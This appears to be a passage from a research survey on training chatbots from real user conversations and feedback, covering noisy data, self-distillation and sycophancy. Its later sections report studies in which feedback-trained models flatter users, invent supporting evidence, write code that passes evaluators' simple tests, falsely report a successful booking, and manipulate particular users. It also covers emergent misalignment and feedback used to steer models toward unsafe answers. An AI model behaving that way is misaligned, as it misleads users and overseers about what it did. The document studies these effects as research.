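Imitation's greater vulnerability to bad data may not fully explain this contrast, because the experiment cannot separate the effect of copying mistakes from the effect of copying a weaker model. The replies came from GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI models released in 2023. GPT-3.5 Turbo does worse than Qwen3-4B on many of these tests, so imitating even its best replies could have lowered the scores. The curation also put imitation at a disadvantage because it favoured conversations with complaints, and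 users expressed some dissatisfaction in more than half of those selected. The researchers present the experiment only as a check that self-distillation does something different from imitation.

The age of the replies also complicates self-distillation. In its pure form, the method scores replies that the current model has just written. With WildChat, it scored replies from other models, including some that Qwen would have been unlikely to write. The researchers acknowledge that this biases the training, so their theory does not guarantee the improvement they found in practice.

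### DRIFT: learning from complaints

Several other methods train on ordinary conversations without paid labelling, but they differ in how much of the data they discard first. *DRIFT* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses only conversations in which users were dissatisfied. These made up about 12% of the 88,920 conversations considered, compared with 5% in which users expressed satisfaction. The researchers identified these conversations using existing labels from GPT-4, which had applied criteria learned from conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down.

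DRIFT treats a reply the user complained about as the worse of two answers. The current model writes the other answer when given the complaint and an instruction to improve. Training then makes the new answer more likely relative to the old one, and the cycle repeats with the updated model. No reward model checks whether the new answer is better, so the method relies on the assumption that a reply somebody complained about is usually worse than a fresh attempt.

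After two rounds of DRIFT, a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters rose from 48.7 to 51.7 on WildBench, a test made from difficult WildChat requests. Its win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 37.7% to 46.6%. Adjusted for answer length, it rose only from 39.7% to 42.7%, so longer answers probably explain much of the unadjusted gain. Most of the adjusted gain came before DRIFT began. The researchers had first trained the model on 491 conversations in which a revised reply turned a dissatisfied user into a satisfied one, which alone raised the adjusted rate to 42.1%.

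In one comparison, they used an existing method called SPIN to train the same model to prefer replies that had satisfied users over its own. The model's WildBench score fell to 37.9 after two rounds. Users had liked these replies, so they were presumably better than average, yet moving towards them still made the model worse. This suggests that the age of the replies accounts for at least part of the damage that Kleine Buening and colleagues saw in the imitation experiment.

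### Reinforcement learning from user conversations

Jin and colleagues developed two methods for learning from WildChat. The first rewrites replies in response to users' feedback. GPT-4o classified 26.5% of users' messages as further attempts at the same task with some feedback, and only these led to a rewrite. The rewrites helped only a little until a reward model removed the bad ones.

That result is hard to reconcile with the idea that a better training method makes filtering unnecessary, because Jin and colleagues had also moved away from imitation, finding that training the model to prefer the rewrites over the originals worked better than training it to copy them. The difference probably comes from how each method handles a poor message. Confused feedback from a user may lead to a poor rewrite, which still becomes a complete training example with the same weight as a good one. Self-distillation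 produces no new text, and a message that tells the model nothing about its reply leads to scores near zero.

The second method needs no reaction from the user. A language model summarises a user's preferences from their past conversations, the chatbot writes 64 answers to a request, and a reward model uses the summary to choose the best and worst. This raised a small Llama model's score on AlpacaEval 2 from 20.9% to 77.9%. The same procedure without the summaries reached 77.0%, so nearly all of the gain on that test came from the reward model. The summaries helped more on a test of whether answers suited a particular user, adding 8.3 points.

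### Live correction and lists of preferences

In *OpenClaw-RL*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) built a system that trains a personal assistant while people use it. After each user message, a judge model votes on whether the last reply was good, bad or neither. It also checks whether the message contains a usable correction and, if it does, condenses the correction into a short hint. The system scores the reply word by word only when there is a hint, by comparing each word's probability with and without it. The researchers added this check because hints extracted from messages without corrections made training unstable.

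In the main experiment, language models played a student, a teaching assistant and a teacher, each with a preferred style. Training on the hints alone took an average of 29.7 conversations to satisfy them, compared with 14.1 for the votes alone and 10.3 for both. Hints contain more detail than votes, but many messages contain no hints. In a separate test on tasks that use software tools, a few extreme scores could distort training. Answers grew steadily longer, and by the end half of them hit the length limit. Capping the scores reduced that share to a fifth.

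Hwang, Mitra and colleagues (2026), in *Hypotheses-Guided Self Distillation for Continual Personalization*, object that self-distillation on raw conversations leaves it unclear which preferences the model has learned. Their system writes a list of guesses about the user, each with a confidence from 1 to 5, and revises it as the conversations continue. Both teacher and student see the list. In a test where simulated users commented on writing style after every answer, self-distillation on the raw conversations beat the untrained models in 84.5% to 89.0% of comparisons. Adding the list and a summary of the conversations raised this to between 88.2% and 92.1%. The raw conversations worked well here, but these simulated users supply much cleaner data than the public does.

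The table compares what each method still leaves out before or during training.

| Method | What it leaves out | What makes the decision |
|---|---|---|
| Self-distillation, curated set | About 97% of WildChat conversations | Labels from GPT-4 |
| Self-distillation, random set | Only replies that have no follow-up | No filter |
| DRIFT | Conversations without dissatisfaction, about 88% | Labels from GPT-4 |
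| Rewrites by Jin and colleagues | Messages without feedback, some users, poor rewrites | GPT-4o, a second language model and a reward model |
| OpenClaw-RL | Messages without a correction, when scoring words | A judge model |
| Preference lists by Hwang and colleagues | Details that reveal no lasting preference | The chatbot's own model |

Only the random set comes close to unfiltered conversation data, and it gave the weaker of the two self-distillation results. *CharacterFlywheel* (2026), a report on a commercial chatbot in public use, describes models that predict users' reactions, but calls how to use those reactions effectively in reinforcement learning "an open research question".

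### Honest and hostile feedback look the same

Self-distillation ignores irrelevant messages, but a hostile message can be relevant. If someone asks for dangerous instructions and complains about the refusal, the complaint makes the words of the refusal less likely, just as the comma after "YES" became less likely. The method cannot distinguish such a complaint from an honest one, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that users could steer a model towards unsafe behaviour through repeated conversations.

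Their own theory leads to the same conclusion. If users choose their messages according to what they want, and the model interprets those messages ideally, the method trains the model to give each user more of what that user wants, whether or not it is reasonable. The model can also change quickly. In a simulation, a user who liked short, casual answers preferred the trained model over the original in more than 85% of comparisons after 50 exchanges. When the researchers reversed the user's preferences after 250 exchanges, the model soon adapted to the new ones.

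Mistaken feedback can do similar damage even when it isn't hostile. *Be My Tutor* (2026) describes language models that learn from one another's comments, with a rule that leaves out tutors that seem not to understand the subject. When the teacher's prompt included comments from the excluded tutors, correct answers became wrong 2.4 times as often as with comments from the others. So choosing whose feedback to use helped even though the training method was a form of self-distillation.

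A better model may not solve the problem, because self-distillation relies on the model changing its answer in response to the user. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) reports that models which readily accept a user's correct answer also tend to give in when the user is wrong, with a correlation of 0.90 between the two among open-weight models. Kleine Buening and colleagues suggest adding principles to the teacher's prompt so that it weighs a user's message against them, but they have not tested this. Prompts that told models to resist pressure from users made them give in less often, but also made them somewhat less likely to accept the valid corrections that self-distillation learns from.

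## Which faults do harm: typos, misunderstood instructions, poor replies

Supporters of the four positions are talking about different faults. Hancock and colleagues left typos and confused answers in their data, while Ju and colleagues wanted to remove labels that trolls had falsified. Both groups could be right, because errors that people make independently do much less damage than errors that all bias a model in the same direction.

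### Why random errors partly cancel out

Suppose people mark replies as good (+1) or bad (−1), and each mark has a probability r of being wrong, whatever the reply. For a reply that is really good, the average mark is

(1 − r) × 1 + r × (−1) = 1 − 2r

Without errors the average would be 1. With 10% errors it is 0.8, which still points the right way but more weakly. A model has to pick this signal out from everything else that varies between conversations, and wrong marks do nothing to reduce that variation. Random variation in an average shrinks with the square root of the number of examples, so a signal that is only (1 − 2r) times as strong takes about

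1 / (1 − 2r)²

times as many examples to learn.

| Wrong marks | Strength of the signal | Examples needed |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.0 | 1 × |
| 10% | 0.8 | 1.6 × |
| 20% | 0.6 | 2.8 × |
| 30% | 0.4 | 6.3 × |
| 40% | 0.2 | 25 × |
| 50% | 0 | No number is enough |

At 50% the marks are no better than coin tosses, and above that the model learns the opposite of the truth.

By this rule, it is better to keep all the data when errors are random and fairly rare. If 10% of marks are wrong, a model learns about as much from 1,000 uncleaned marks as from 640 clean ones. A filter that catches all 100 wrong marks is therefore worth using only if it keeps more than 640 of the 900 correct ones. The developers of a popular chatbot can also make up the difference by waiting a little longer to collect more conversations.

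This argument fails when errors mostly go in one direction. If people often praise bad replies but never condemn good ones, the average mark is too high, and more examples only increase the model's confidence in the wrong value. The argument also fails when the error rate depends on the content. Suppose refusals of dangerous requests make up 12% of replies, a tenth of all marks are wrong, and all the wrong marks fall on those refusals. Five in six marks on refusals are then wrong, so the model learns to avoid refusing even though it does well on everything else. The reward model trained on WildChat reactions failed in much the same way because of complaints that made up only 0.3% of its data.

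Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, compared random errors with systematic errors. They trained a small model to sort customers' messages, for example by the department that should handle them, and replaced some of the labels on its 2,818 training examples with wrong ones. In some runs they chose the wrong labels at random. In another they always used the label that models trained on clean data were most likely to confuse with the right one, so that login questions were labelled as password questions.

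| Wrong labels | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 86.9% |
| 10%, random | 86.7% |
| 20%, random | 83.5% |
| 40%, random | 78.1% |
| 20%, always the most confusable option | 79.4% |

Khan and Misri also trained the model on smaller clean sets, so these losses can be roughly converted into numbers of examples. With 20% random errors, the full set did about as well as 1,150 clean examples, so the model needed about 2.5 times as many. The rule gives 2.8, but it strictly applies only to labels with two options. With systematic errors, the full set did about as well as 540 clean examples, so the model needed about five times as many. Each noisy result comes from a single training run on messages that a language model wrote. The researchers also used the test set to find the confusable options, which may exaggerate the difference.

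### Faults in ten collections of dialogue

*Sources of Noise in Dialogue and How to Deal with Them* (Chen and Yu, 2023) examined faults in real collections. Five experts reviewed at least 100 conversations from each of ten collections, four of open-ended conversation and six of tasks such as booking tickets. About 11% of the conversations had at least one fault.

The researchers sorted the faults into two main categories. The first covers wrong labels, inconsistent formats and badly written messages in the training data. The second covers problems that arise in use, such as requests the system was never trained for and messages it cannot interpret. They then trained GPT-2 medium, an OpenAI language model with 345 million parameters, on clean and damaged versions of the same data, with the damage set at 10%. They tested each type of fault four times, on various datasets and tasks.

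| Fault | How Chen and Yu produced it | Average loss |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion between labels | Swapped a label for a similar one | 0.89% |
| Errors on difficult messages | Added, replaced or dropped a label | 2.25% |
| Spam from annotators | Used one of three common labels or stock phrases | 9.68% |
| Badly written messages | Inserted unrelated sentences, shuffled words or awkward remarks about the task | 8.38% |
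| Inconsistent formats | Kept entries such as "Friday" where a clock time belonged | 7.89% |
| Unfamiliar requests | Left some topics out of training | 16.3% |
| Unclear messages | Had a model reword them | 5.45% |

Chen and Yu conclude that ordinary label errors do little harm to models, but that faults specific to dialogue do hurt performance. Part of this pattern arises because the tasks differed from one fault to another. Spam reduced performance by 18.1% and 15.9% when the model wrote replies, but by only 3.4% and 1.4% when it chose labels. Across all the faults, the median loss was 10.3% for writing replies and 0.9% for labelling single messages. The safest conclusion for chatbots is that bad text in the training target substantially reduces performance, whichever fault produced it.

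The spam was also systematic noise because it repeated the same three phrases. A crowdworker who answers "ok" to everything adds the same kind of error. This supports using filters that detect repeated bland replies.

Label errors can still do a lot of harm when they are common. Chen and Yu found them in about a third of the conversations in the original version of MultiWOZ, a collection about travel and restaurant bookings. They removed the labels that a trained model disagreed with, and accuracy at tracking what the user wanted rose from 39.8% to 53.7%. Real faults also tended to cluster in particular conversations, contrary to the assumption behind the rule for random errors.

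Their fault rates apply only to carefully collected data, of which spam affected under 2% and offensive language about 0.2%. In BlenderBot 3's public conversations, by contrast, paid raters judged 10.3% of the human turns inappropriate.

### Typing mistakes in the user's message

In chatbot training data, most typing mistakes are in the user's messages, which training software normally masks when computing the loss. Several experiments suggest that these mistakes are harmless and can even be useful.

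*Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) compared the effects of mistakes in the input with those of wrong answers. Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a smaller set of examples. The researchers damaged up to 40% of these examples by either misspelling about one input word in ten, adding grammatical errors to the input, or replacing the answer with a wrong one. The table shows scores on clean test questions after 40% of the examples were damaged. The three tasks use different measures, so scores can be compared only within a row.

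| Task and model | Clean data | Typos in input | Grammar errors in input | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment, Qwen2 | 94.4 | 94.2 | 94.3 | 57.7 |
| Sentiment, Llama-2 | 94.1 | 94.1 | 93.8 | 85.1 |
| Reading questions, Qwen2 | 68.0 | 69.6 | 70.6 | 49.7 |
| Reading questions, Llama-2 | 85.7 | 83.7 | 86.5 | 73.9 |
| Translation, Qwen2 | 44.8 | 44.5 | 44.2 | 42.7 |
| Translation, Llama-2 | 52.0 | 52.0 | 52.7 | 50.4 |

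The sentiment task has only two labels, so the rule for random errors applies, and Qwen2's accuracy fell close to the 50% that guessing would give. The typos barely changed any of the scores. The comparison is uneven because a wrong answer makes the whole target wrong, while the typos left most of the input readable. Some results are also erratic. For example, Llama-2 did slightly better at sentiment with 30% of the labels wrong than with none.

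Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (2025), in *Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, ran a similar test on models with 7 to 72 billion parameters. They took about 123,000 instructions with good answers and garbled different shares of the instructions, from none to all, by misspelling, deleting, shuffling, replacing or inserting words. The largest Llama model scored 78.6% on a general knowledge test when trained with every instruction garbled and 78.1% when trained on the originals. When the test instructions were also garbled, it scored 72.8% and 71.4% respectively. The smaller models gained less consistently. Misspelling made up only a sixth of the garbling, so the results apply to careless writing in general rather than typos alone.

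Alajrami and colleagues suggest that models can often infer the task from the text that accompanies an instruction. A misspelled word usually leaves enough information to recover the meaning, but a wrong word may not. For example, the large Llama model correctly answered a question about adjective order when two words in the instruction were misspelled, but failed when "following" replaced "correct", which changed the question's meaning.

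Cleaning up users' messages in the training data could even make an assistant worse, because practice on faulty text seems to help models handle it. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) reports that realistic typing mistakes in prompts reduce the performance of small and large models, and that training models to follow instructions may make them more vulnerable. In *A Representation Level Analysis of NMT Model Robustness to Grammatical Errors*, Issam, Semerci and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned translation models on source sentences that each contained one grammatical error. For wrong articles, the gap between one model's scores on correct and faulty sentences shrank from 0.74 points to 0.01, and its translations of correct sentences did not get worse.

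### Typing mistakes in the training target

No experiment appears to have added ordinary typos to the targets alone, so it is unclear how much a chatbot that imitates human turns learns to misspell.

In theory, random slips should do little harm. If the training data contains "dog" 990 times and ten different misspellings once each, the model learns that "dog" is by far the most likely spelling. A system that always writes the most likely word would then spell it correctly, while one that chooses words partly at random would occasionally make a mistake. A model is more likely to pick up habits such as writing "ur", because people repeat them in the same form. The fantasy game's players often wrote this way, which suited the game but would not suit a bank's assistant.

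Scaria, Kennedy and Subramani (2025), in *Sensitivity of Small Language Models to Fine-tuning Data Contamination*, tested an extreme case by training models with up to 4 billion parameters on questions and answers, with the letters or word order reversed in some of the answers. When a quarter of the training answers were reversed, the models reversed nearly all of their own. A small model can therefore adopt a consistent pattern in most of its writing even when only a minority of its training answers contain it. Random misspellings don't follow a single rule as reversed text does, so they may not have the same effect.

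A direct test would train three models on the same human conversations: one with the typing mistakes corrected, one with mistakes only in the contexts and one with mistakes only in the targets. Counting the misspellings in each model's replies would show how much it had learned to copy the mistakes. Until someone runs this test, a cautious developer could correct the spelling in the targets and leave the contexts as they are.

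### Misunderstood instructions

The harm from people misreading a task is harder to estimate, because no experiment seems to separate it from other faults. The closest evidence comes from Scaria and colleagues, who trained models on data that paired some questions with answers to other questions. As the share of mismatched answers rose to 100%, average accuracy fell gradually from about 80% to zero. Mismatched answers have little in common with one another, so a model can't learn an alternative pattern from them until they become very common.

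The researchers also tried answers that kept the requested format but contradicted the content, such as a poem using the opposite of the words requested. Models trained on these did the same in up to about 70% of their answers, and larger, more capable models tended to learn the faulty patterns more readily. The smallest share of bad answers tested was 25%, far above the rates Chen and Yu found in real collections.

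Real misunderstandings probably lie between these two cases. Crowdworkers who misread the same instructions are likely to do so in a few common ways, for example by reviewing the chatbot when they should be talking to it. Chen and Yu put remarks about the data collection in their "unnatural" category, the most common fault in the writing at 4.8%. They injected awkward sentences about the task together with unrelated sentences and shuffled words, so the harm done by the awkward sentences alone remains unknown.

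Whether a fault does harm also depends on what the example is used for. The self-feeding chatbot still learned from corrections that could not have served as replies, because it was trained to predict corrections as a separate task. The same text would probably have done more harm among the ordinary replies.

To measure the effect of misunderstood instructions, researchers could have reviewers find the messages in a real collection whose writers misunderstood the task. They could then train three models: one on the whole collection, one with those messages removed, and one with valid messages in their place. Comparing the first two would show whether removing the messages helps. The third would show how much a better-written task description could have improved the model.

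### Wrong answers

Researchers have better measurements of the harm done by wrong answers, at least those inserted on purpose. For *How Much of Your Data Can Suck?*, Ouyang, T and Jin (2025) fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in each of four subjects and varied the share of wrong answers. Another language model then judged the fine-tuned models' answers to 100 new questions per subject. The table shows how many answers it rated poor or dangerous after training with obviously wrong answers.

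| Wrong training answers | Coding | Finance | Health | Law |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No fine-tuning | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 10% | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 25% | 5 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 50% | 10 | 10 | 9 | 8 |
| 75% | 29 | 57 | 55 | 41 |
| 90% | 49 | 84 | 75 | 90 |

This table shows almost no harm at 10% or 25% wrong data, although Ouyang and colleagues conclude that even 10% causes a dramatic drop in performance and safety. Fewer answers were rated excellent, however. In finance, the number fell from 89 without fine-tuning to 16 with 10% wrong data and 14 with 25%. The two fine-tuned results are so close that the errors may have had little to do with the fall. The style of the training answers could explain it, but the researchers did not fine-tune a model on correct answers alone to check.

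GPT-4o probably tolerated so many errors because it could already give most of the correct answers. A new model could learn nothing from its labels if half of them were wrong at random, but GPT-4o only had to keep what it had learned earlier. A chatbot that has to learn new facts from its users would not have this protection.

Solutions with wrong final answers can also be useful training data, even more useful than correct solutions whose steps are out of order. In *LLMs Can Easily Learn to Reason from Demonstrations*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) trained a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters on about 4,600 long, machine-written solutions to mathematics problems. Its average score on four tests rose from 56.7% to 66.3% after training on correct solutions, and to 63.1% after training on the same number with wrong final answers. Shuffling the steps of every correct solution removed the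 whole gain, leaving the score at 56.1%, and inserting stray steps lowered it to as little as 44.5%.

Removing wrong solutions without replacing them can make a model worse. In *Hint Tuning* (2026), a model trained on 1,000 unfiltered solutions scored 50.0% on a mathematics competition, while one trained on only the 421 correct solutions scored 43.3%. The filter had mostly removed long attempts at hard problems. As in the fantasy game, filtering left better examples but fewer of them.

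Models can also learn more easily from text that resembles their own. *Shape of Thought* (2025) reports that training on a stronger model's solutions with wrong final answers could work better than training on human-written solutions. These mathematics results may not apply to chatbots' conversations with the public, because a user's careless reply usually contains no chain of reasoning to learn from and its wording may be far from the model's own.

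### Consistently harmful advice

Training on wrong answers about one subject can also change how a model behaves on others. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reports that GPT-4o gave harmful answers to unrelated questions after training on only bad advice in a narrow field, an effect called emergent misalignment. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly larger effect than obviously wrong advice. This training data is an extreme case of errors in the same direction, since every example shows an assistant giving bad advice.

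Mixing in correct answers greatly reduced the effect. In Ouyang and colleagues' finance experiments, training on advice that was 90% subtly wrong led to harmful answers to 38.9% of unrelated questions. At 75% the figure was 5.0%, and at 50% or less it was zero. A few examples can still matter if someone designs them to do harm. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* cites earlier work in which as few as ten adversarial examples weakened a model's safety training.

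It is unclear whether ordinary users' messages could cause emergent misalignment. In *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026) searched a million web documents for text related to the harmful behaviour and found many stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these human-written documents did not reliably make models misaligned, but fine-tuning on machine-written instructions and responses with the same content did. The two sets differed in both format and authorship, so either could explain the result. Fine-tuning on hostile conversations, which combine human writing with a question-and-answer format, would be a useful next test.

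## Whether a satisfied user means a good reply

Filtering conversations by user satisfaction assumes that software can tell from a message whether the user was satisfied, and that satisfied users received good replies. The second assumption could be false even if the first is true, because people like to hear that they are right. Users' reactions may therefore contain errors that mostly go in the same direction, and such errors do the most harm.

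### How often users react, and why

Liu and colleagues labelled every user message after the first in 74 conversations from LMSYS and 34 from WildChat, and found that praise was rare. They found feedback of some kind in 43 of the 74 second messages in LMSYS and in 30 of the 34 in WildChat. From the fifth message onwards, all but one message in each collection contained feedback.

These figures seem to conflict with those of Peng and colleagues, whose language model classified 82% of WildChat follow-ups as neutral. Liu and colleagues studied far fewer conversations and also counted more things as feedback, including rephrased requests and requests for missing information. A user who asks the bot to label a graph's y-axis has pointed out a gap without sounding unhappy, so a satisfaction estimate would probably miss that message.

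People don't fully agree on what counts as feedback either. Two of the researchers separately labelled about 54 conversations and measured their agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. Kappa was 0.70 for whether a message contained feedback and 0.60 for what kind it was. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini found 69.2% of the feedback in short excerpts that always ended with feedback, but just over a third when it had to label whole conversations.

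Liu and colleagues also looked at what provoked the reactions. Refusals made up less than 3% of replies and were about as common before praise as before complaints, so most complaints seem to be about poor answers. Praise was harder to interpret, because in both collections the requests that led to it were slightly more toxic than average, and some users were thanking the model for answering something it should have refused. The praised replies followed the best-written requests in WildChat but the worst-written in LMSYS, where many of these requests were attempts to get round the model's safety training and users gave praise as encouragement.

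### Training on the content of complaints

What a user asks for in a complaint may be more useful than the displeasure it shows. To test this, Liu and colleagues had GPT-4o-mini write new versions of 20,000 replies that users had complained about, using either the request and the complaint or the request alone. They then trained two small models, Vicuna and Mistral, to give the new replies to the original requests. The table shows the results with WildChat data. MT-Bench has 80 short, two-part questions written for the test, while WildBench has longer, more complex requests.

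| Training data | MT-Bench, Vicuna | MT-Bench, Mistral | WildBench, Vicuna | WildBench, Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 6.09 | 3.09 | 26.0 | −19.0 |
| New answers to random requests | 6.19 | 5.96 | 28.7 | 56.2 |
| New answers to requests that drew complaints | 6.38 | 5.77 | 28.0 | 51.7 |
| Answers rewritten to address the complaint | 6.86 | 6.32 | 23.4 | 31.8 |

Of the three methods, using the complaint gave the best results on MT-Bench and the worst on WildBench. With LMSYS data, it again did worse on WildBench, and it helped only Vicuna on MT-Bench.

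Liu and colleagues suggest that WildBench requests already state clearly what the user wants, and that a model trained to guess unspoken wishes follows clear instructions less closely. This is plausible because, if one user asks for more detail after seeing a reply, the training teaches the model to give that detail to everyone who makes the original request.

Using only whether feedback was positive or negative, and ignoring its content, did no better. When the researchers trained Vicuna towards praised replies and away from criticised ones, its WildBench score fell from 26.0 to 24.3 with WildChat data and to 21.3 with LMSYS data.

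### Faults that a model cannot find by itself

Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026), in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, argue that such results underrate feedback because the language models that grade the answers are biased against it. They took a strong model's answers to 500 hard requests, mostly in coding and mathematics, and had another model damage each answer in four ways. In one example, the second model changed a database command so that it deleted every account instead of only the inactive ones.

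Two models then revised the damaged answers, with and without a simulated user's explanation of the fault. The researchers repeated the experiment with 1,000 complaints from real conversations. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, checked whether each revision fixed the fault. It also compared the two revisions without being told about the feedback. The last column of the table covers only cases where only the revision made with feedback fixed the fault, so Gemini should always have preferred that revision.

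| Answers and revising model | Fixed without feedback | Fixed with feedback | Judge preferred the fixed answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damaged answers, Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 54.6% |
| Damaged answers, Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 80.9% |
| Real conversations, Gemini 3 Flash | 70% | 89% | 34% |
| Real conversations, Qwen3-8B | 26% | 53% | 54% |

The judge could also declare a tie, which counted as a mistake, so 34% is not directly comparable with a coin toss. The judge could detect the faults when nothing else differed, since it chose the original answer over the damaged one at least 96.6% of the time. But revisions made without feedback contained more stylistic changes, which the judge seems to have favored.

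Gemini 3 Flash also judged revisions less accurately when it could not find the fault itself. When it compared Qwen's revisions, it chose the fixed answer 87.7% of the time for faults it had repaired unaided, and 72.2% of the time for those it had repaired only with feedback. A filter built on a model's own judgments is therefore most likely to discard the corrections that would teach the model something new. Such a filter can still be worth using, since Jin and colleagues gained a great deal by dropping rewrites that a reward model scored poorly.

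The fix rates probably exaggerate the value of feedback. The simulated user explained the right correction and the judge then checked for that same correction, so the feedback told both models what the judge would look for. In the real conversations, the judge checked whether the revision did what the user had asked, so obeying a mistaken user counted as a success. Human checks agreed well with the judge's on the damaged answers (kappa 0.81) but poorly on the real ones (0.24). A smaller experiment largely avoided the first problem by having the simulated user say only that the answer was wrong. With that feedback, Gemini still fixed 3.4 points more of the faults and Qwen 10.3 points more.

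Biased judges may not fully explain the WildBench losses. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge for both tests, with the same instructions, and training on complaints raised one score while lowering the other. The bias could be worse on harder questions, as Don-Yehiya and colleagues' results would suggest, but they did not train any models. Repeating the training and having expert readers mark the results would help settle the question.

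### The ChatGPT update that users liked

Even if software could measure user satisfaction perfectly, training a model on it could produce sycophancy, a tendency to tell users what they want to hear.

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to ChatGPT's GPT-4o model and began withdrawing it three days later. The new version flattered people, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes to the use of memory and newer data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI's early view was that together they had weakened the main reward signal, which had kept sycophancy in check. It thought the ratings had probably made the sycophancy worse, since users sometimes favour agreeable replies.

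The automatic tests had generally looked good, but none of the tests required for a launch measured sycophancy. In a small trial, users seemed to like the new model. Some of OpenAI's expert testers had said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, and some were concerned about its tone, although none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI launched the update because the users had responded well, and later called this the wrong decision. The trial was a poor safeguard because it measured user approval, which the new reward had trained the model to get.

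OpenAI said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. Several things changed at once, so neither account shows how much of the damage came from the ratings.

### A controlled test of training on approval

For *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Meta trained three versions of a Llama model that differed only in how much weight their training gave to user approval. All three received the same rewards for helpfulness and safety. Two were also rewarded for replies that were likely to earn a heart, an emoji that users of Meta's chatbot can attach to a message. The researchers then randomly assigned real users to the three versions, and each version answered at least a million prompts.

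| | No weight on hearts | Weight of 0.1 | Weight of 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in hearts received | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Replies became more cheerful but not longer, and both trained versions asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original. Users often give a heart as they leave, so the model learned to say goodbye. One sample reply to a greeting was "It was nice chatting with you", and the version with the higher weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn.

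The helpfulness score came from a reward model trained on expert annotators' judgements. Annotators would probably have liked the replies less, but that does not necessarily mean that users were worse off. The gain in approval was also tiny in absolute terms. Users give a heart to about one message in a thousand, so a 28% increase means 28 more hearts per 100,000 messages. The reward model that predicted hearts was poor at telling true replies from false ones and sometimes gave low scores to proper refusals.

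### Errors that users cannot see

Confident errors are harder to notice than goodbyes. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained small models on rewards that imitated human approval. They then gave evaluators three minutes to check an answer about a long passage, or ten minutes to check a program. Training raised the share of outputs that evaluators accepted by 6.0 to 14.3 percentage points, depending on the task and the reward, but hardly changed the share that were correct.

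Training made wrong answers more convincing. The reward model was built from the votes of visitors to Chatbot Arena, the website behind the LMSYS data. After models were trained with it, evaluators accepted 70.2% of wrong answers about the passages, up from 46.7%, and the rate for wrong programs rose by 18.3 percentage points. The trained models invented supporting evidence and wrote less readable code that passed the simple tests evaluators tended to try. Wen and colleagues had recruited experienced evaluators and paid them more for correct verdicts, so hiring judges does not remove the problem if they have too little time.

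Users are even less able to judge a reply when they cannot see the work it describes. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained a small Llama model on ratings from simulated users, some of whom wanted to book a ticket. The booking tool failed, but the users could not see this and gave poor ratings when the model admitted it. The model learned to report a successful booking or to suggest that the trip was a bad idea.

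In another experiment, Williams and colleagues designed only 2% of the simulated users to reward harmful advice. The model learned to recognise these users from their background and treated everyone else normally, so average ratings would not have revealed the problem. Using language models to filter bad conversations out of the training data helped in some settings but led to subtler manipulation in others. Because the researchers designed these users, the experiment shows how training responds to such people but not how common they are.

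The effect spreads to everyone when the model can't identify which users want validation. *Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (2026) reports that a model trained for satisfaction on a mixed population came to endorse all users more readily, although it could still distinguish those at fault from those who were not.

Real ratings show some of the same pattern. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used software to examine more than 500,000 rated interactions with Anthropic's Claude. Conversations that could distort a user's beliefs, or in which the user handed over moral judgements or personal decisions, received a higher share of thumbs-up than average. So did conversations in which users appeared to have adopted false beliefs. The share was well below average where users had acted on Claude's words against their own values, and many of those users expressed regret.

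People choose whether to rate a conversation, and nobody knows how these users would have rated a different reply, so the figures do not prove that they liked the harmful part. The figures do, however, raise a doubt about OpenAI's plan to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. Waiting would give people time to regret a message they had sent, but someone who still believes a false claim will stay satisfied.

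### How strongly people prefer flattery

In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, Naveed and Fain (2026) had 200 people each discuss policy questions with one of four versions of the same model. They told one version to put accuracy before agreement, told two others to flatter to different degrees, and gave the fourth no special instructions. In a separate test, a simulated user repeatedly pushed wrong answers. The version told to put accuracy first ended with 81.9% of its answers right, compared with 59.6% for the uninstructed version and 8.7% for the most flattering one.

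Participants rated the accurate version 3.76 out of 5 for satisfaction, against 4.41 for the uninstructed one. Versions that flattered more than the uninstructed one scored no higher than it did. The accurate version may have scored lower because of its tone, since the instructions changed tone and agreement together. Participants also had little chance to notice its accuracy, because the policy questions were matters of opinion. In a second study, 198 people revised emails with the model's feedback, and the quality of their final drafts did not differ noticeably between versions.

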